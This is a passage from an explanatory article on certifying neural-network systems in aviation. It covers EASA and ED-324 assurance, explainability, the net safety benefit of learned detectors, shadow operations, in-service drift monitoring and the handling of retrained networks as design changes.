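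### Does good process mean good behaviour?

Littlewood and Strigini complained that regulators accept evidence that cannot establish a failure rate. Their complaint also applies to learning assurance, because a developer could document every dataset, justify every setting and still produce a network that misplaces runways at dusk.

SAE International and EUROCAE partly address this problem in ED-324 with an approach they call performance-based, which sets thresholds for performance and acceptable error. EASA likewise requires measured results on images not used to train the network. At the industry panel, Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace argued that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network.

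The limit to level C strengthens this answer, because 300,000 failure-free hours can support the failure rate normally associated with that level, whereas the rate for a catastrophic failure would take 3 billion. Regulators are therefore starting at a level where developers can still measure a system's behaviour, at least in principle. Process evidence is still necessary, because a test score means little if the labels were wrong or the developers had already seen the test images.

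The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI to meet the same certification standards as any other system, with humans as the only decision-makers. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. Read strictly, this would exclude almost every large neural network, however well it performed. EASA has a weaker requirement, that systems give pilots useful explanations in flight and give engineers and accident investigators more technical ones. An explanation can help an investigator find a shortcut the model has learned, but it does not show that the model's next answer will be right.

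### Could caution cost lives?

Certifiers traditionally assess what happens when a system fails and give little credit for the accidents it prevents. Suppose a pilot overlooks 10 of every 100 aircraft on a collision course, and a learned detector finds 9 of those 10. Together they miss only 1 in 100, so rejecting the detector because it misses one aircraft in ten would make flying more dangerous.

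The detector's benefit depends on how pilots respond to having it and on whether they and the detector miss the same aircraft. Suppose pilots look outside less and overlook 30 aircraft instead of 10. If the detector finds 27 of them, only 3 go unnoticed. But if a low sun hides many of the same aircraft from both, and the detector finds only half of the 30, then 15 go unnoticed, more than the 10 that pilots missed before. Engineers therefore have to test pilots and the detector together, because the detector's score alone doesn't show how many aircraft both will miss.

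EASA accepts part of the objection. In its September 2026 paper, it says that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit that conventional methods could not achieve, but that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It told Halldale that its framework lets low-risk applications advance faster. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of Proposed Issue 03, EASA could also lower a system's required assurance level by one if the system had a "net safety benefit", meaning that it demonstrably made operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. The blog summary is informal, so the final terms may differ.

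The same summary describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real flights to gather data. If the system's output has no effect on those flights, a developer can compare that output with what the pilot saw and did without exposing anyone to the system's errors. Such trials are probably the best way to resolve this dispute because they can reveal a real benefit before approval, though they cannot show whether pilots will grow careless once they rely on the system.

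### After approval

EASA wants the system to record enough data for the operator to check that crews use it safely and for the manufacturer to check that it still performs as expected. Accident investigators also need the sequence of inputs and outputs, stored on board in memory that survives a crash. With such records, investigators could have established whether a learned component played any part in the delivery-drone accidents.

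Engineers can't tell from a log of inputs and outputs alone which outputs were wrong. In the runway example, EASA suggests comparing the camera's estimates with positions from satellite navigation and, where available, the airport's radio landing beams. Approaches with large differences are worth examining.

Drift is slow to show up in error counts because errors are rare. Suppose a fleet makes 2,000 approaches a month and the rate of serious errors rises from one in 1,000 approaches to three in 1,000, so that the expected monthly count rises from 2 to 6. If the manufacturer investigates whenever it sees six or more errors in a month, it will have a false alarm about once in five years, but it has only a 55% chance of noticing the rise in the first month and a 91% chance of noticing it within three months. Changes in the inputs can show up much faster. If dusk approaches rise from 5% to 50%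 of the total, the expected number in the next 40 approaches rises from 2 to 20. The manufacturer can then act before errors accumulate, if it records the time of day.

The usual remedy is to retrain the network with images of the new conditions. EASA does not accept systems that keep learning in flight, so retraining has to take place on the ground, and the manufacturer introduces each new version through a controlled and documented change. Similarly, SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed network as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

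Whether a retrained network counts as a new design depends on what else has changed. The concept paper describes four ways of reusing an approved network and lists the work that must be revisited for each.

| Change | Example | Main work to repeat | Main work that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of use | A different airport | Domain limits, data, training results, tests and most of the implementation | Network design and training requirements |
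| Task | An aircraft detector that must now find drones | Nearly everything | Very little |
| Training software | A newer version of the same tool | Training, tests and implementation | Domain and data |
| Onboard computer | A different processor | Implementation and its tests | Domain, data and training |

In every case, the developers must repeat the final check of the data, the training and the tests. The most common update, in which a manufacturer adds images and retrains the network for the same task, doesn't quite match any of the four. Under existing European rules, it would be a change to an approved design, not a new aircraft type. EASA normally approves major changes itself, while an approved manufacturer can handle minor ones. But the old test results no longer describe the retrained network, so the developers should verify it as if it were new.

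A better average score does not remove that need. Suppose the old network was wrong on 100 of 10,000 test images and the new one is wrong on 80. It may have corrected 60 of the old errors and added 40 new ones. If the new errors are all on images of one airport, landings there have become more dangerous even though the network has improved overall. Developers can look for new errors by comparing the two versions image by image, on both the old test set and fresh images.

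During this work, the approved version is still flying with a known weakness. The manufacturer can narrow the ODD until the new version is ready, for example by telling pilots not to use the display at dusk.
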